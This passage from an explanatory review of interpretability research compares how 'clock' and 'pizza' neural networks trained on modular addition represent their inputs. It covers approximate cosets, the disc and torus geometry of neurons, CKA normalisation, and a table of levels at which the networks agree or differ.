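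The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 11 when divided by 13, it must be 50. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to one coset, and only 50 is in both.

This doesn't work directly for a prime modulus such as 59, which has no smaller factors. But a neuron that follows a wave of frequency 17 can still narrow the possibilities. If its peak is at 0, its next highest values are at 7 and 52, then at 14 and 45, because 17 × 7 is 1 more than a multiple of 59. So the neuron responds to numbers a few steps of 7 away from its peak. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset, and propose that networks find the answer by combining approximate cosets from several frequencies.

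The team tested MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. They could usually replace the neurons with fitted waves without reducing accuracy. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theory predicts. With a modulus of 66, which has smaller factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

This is good evidence that the networks have something in common, but only a very different network would fail the test. McCracken and colleagues note that any neuron following a wave satisfies their theorem about approximate cosets, so two networks that combine waves in different ways would both count as using the algorithm. Networks with the lines and complicated curves that Zhong and colleagues found would be a useful control. McCracken and colleagues also connect their result to the cosets in permutation networks, but they didn't test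 the many groups that lie between modular addition and permutations.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network also adds numbers by combining periodic features through trigonometric identities. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circular structure as a robust finding across studies of modular addition, but most of the transformers Zhong and colleagues trained failed their strict test for it.

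### Looking again at the original networks

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that clock and pizza networks also work the same way at a lower level. They downloaded the two networks that Zhong and colleagues released and examined the hidden neurons' values just before the ReLU. They grouped the neurons by frequency and looked at the shape formed by all the input pairs.

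In their model, a neuron's input is the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b:

$$\cos(w_k a + \phi_a) + \cos(w_k b + \phi_b)$$

If the shifts φ_a and φ_b are equal in every neuron, the points form a flat disc, as they would if the network simply added the two embeddings. If the shifts are independent, the points form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Under the clock formula, the points would form a circle, because the formula's values depend only on a + b.

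Both original networks produced a disc, with two directions explaining more than 99% of the variation in the group examined. An MLP that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, produced a torus. These results are strong evidence against the idea that attention in the clock network adds the angles before the ReLU.

They then compared hundreds of networks by recording which inputs activated each neuron most. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, networks with constant attention differed from those with ordinary attention by 0.02 to 0.03. Both kinds differed from the side-by-side MLPs by 0.17 to 0.21.

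But the same kind of distance was larger on the measurements that Zhong and colleagues had proposed, at 0.21 for distance irrelevance and 0.78 for gradient symmetricity. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the two designs are very close on every measurement. That is hard to accept for gradient symmetricity, since they describe that difference as very strong in their own table. They do show that the two kinds of network overlap, so neither measurement always distinguishes them. Some overlap is expected if networks with ordinary attention sometimes learn the pizza method.

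The reanalysis compared network designs, whereas Zhong and colleagues wanted to classify individual networks. The average difference between two designs could be small even if a few networks used a very different method. Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the reanalysis.

### The two networks, step by step

Measurements show that the networks give the same answers, which is the weakest relation to test. Any stronger claim depends on normalisation, because the pizza network's disc has frequency 17 and the clock network's has frequency 21. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full set of inputs, so if we paired the inputs by number, centred kernel alignment (CKA) between the two discs would be 0. It would also be 0 between two pizza networks with those frequencies.

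We can remove this difference by pairing inputs that have the same angle. In the pizza network, we list the inputs in steps of 7, so that the wave completes one slow cycle. This is safe because multiplying every number by the same constant (other than a multiple of 59) preserves modular sums. McCracken and colleagues used this kind of relabelling and found that example neurons from a clock, a pizza and an MLP looked alike afterwards.

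The right normalisation also depends on the task. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use almost every frequency, which suggested a different and messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that only a few frequencies remain after replacing each number with its discrete logarithm, the power to which some fixed number must be raised to produce it. With a modulus of 7 and powers of 3, the logarithm of 2 is 2 and that of 6 is 3. These add to 5, and 3⁵ and 2 × 6 both leave a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. So the network multiplies by adding logarithms, and the apparent difference from modular addition came from the researchers' choice of frequencies.

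Graph overlap would probably do little to distinguish the clock and pizza networks. Both pass information from the embeddings through attention to one MLP block and then to the output, so their component graphs would look nearly the same. The graphs would differ only if the researcher added a node for the attention pattern, which depends on the input in the clock network but is fixed in the pizza network. This is an inference from the architectures.

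The CKA score would depend on where in the network it was measured. The values here are calculated from the formulas, after pairing inputs by angle, rather than measured. Just before the ReLU, two discs would score 1, but a disc and the circle predicted by the clock formula would score 0. The discs that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found therefore imply a score close to 1 at that point. At the output, the clock and pizza formulas would score 0.81 for a single frequency.

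Researchers have removed circles from the embeddings, and this intervention distinguished the networks. Another intervention would be to replace the clock network's changing attention pattern with its average. If attention does the multiplication, accuracy should collapse. If attention does little more than add the embeddings, as the discs suggest, most of the accuracy should remain. This prediction is also an inference, and the experiment would test the part of the dispute that a change of definition can't settle.

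### Choosing a level

| Level of description | Clock and pizza networks | Evidence | Useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Same | Measured | Replacing one network with the other |
| Combining several waves | Same | Measured, with a test that few networks would fail | Predicting what a new network will learn |
| How the network combines a and b before the ReLU | Disputed, but probably similar | Measured discs; Zhong and colleagues inferred a difference | Explaining what attention does |
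| How confidence depends on a − b | Different | Measured | Predicting errors after the network is damaged or compressed |
| Particular frequencies and neurons | Different | Measured | Editing or monitoring one network |

The networks can therefore differ, as Zhong and colleagues say, and still share an algorithm, as McCracken and colleagues say. The shared waves would be most useful to a scientist who wants to know whether training tends to find similar solutions. They would be little help to an engineer who wants to shrink the pizza network, because it can lose accuracy on near-opposite numbers when it has only a few circles left. Someone who plans to edit a frequency has to find it again in each network, since even two pizza networks may use different frequencies.
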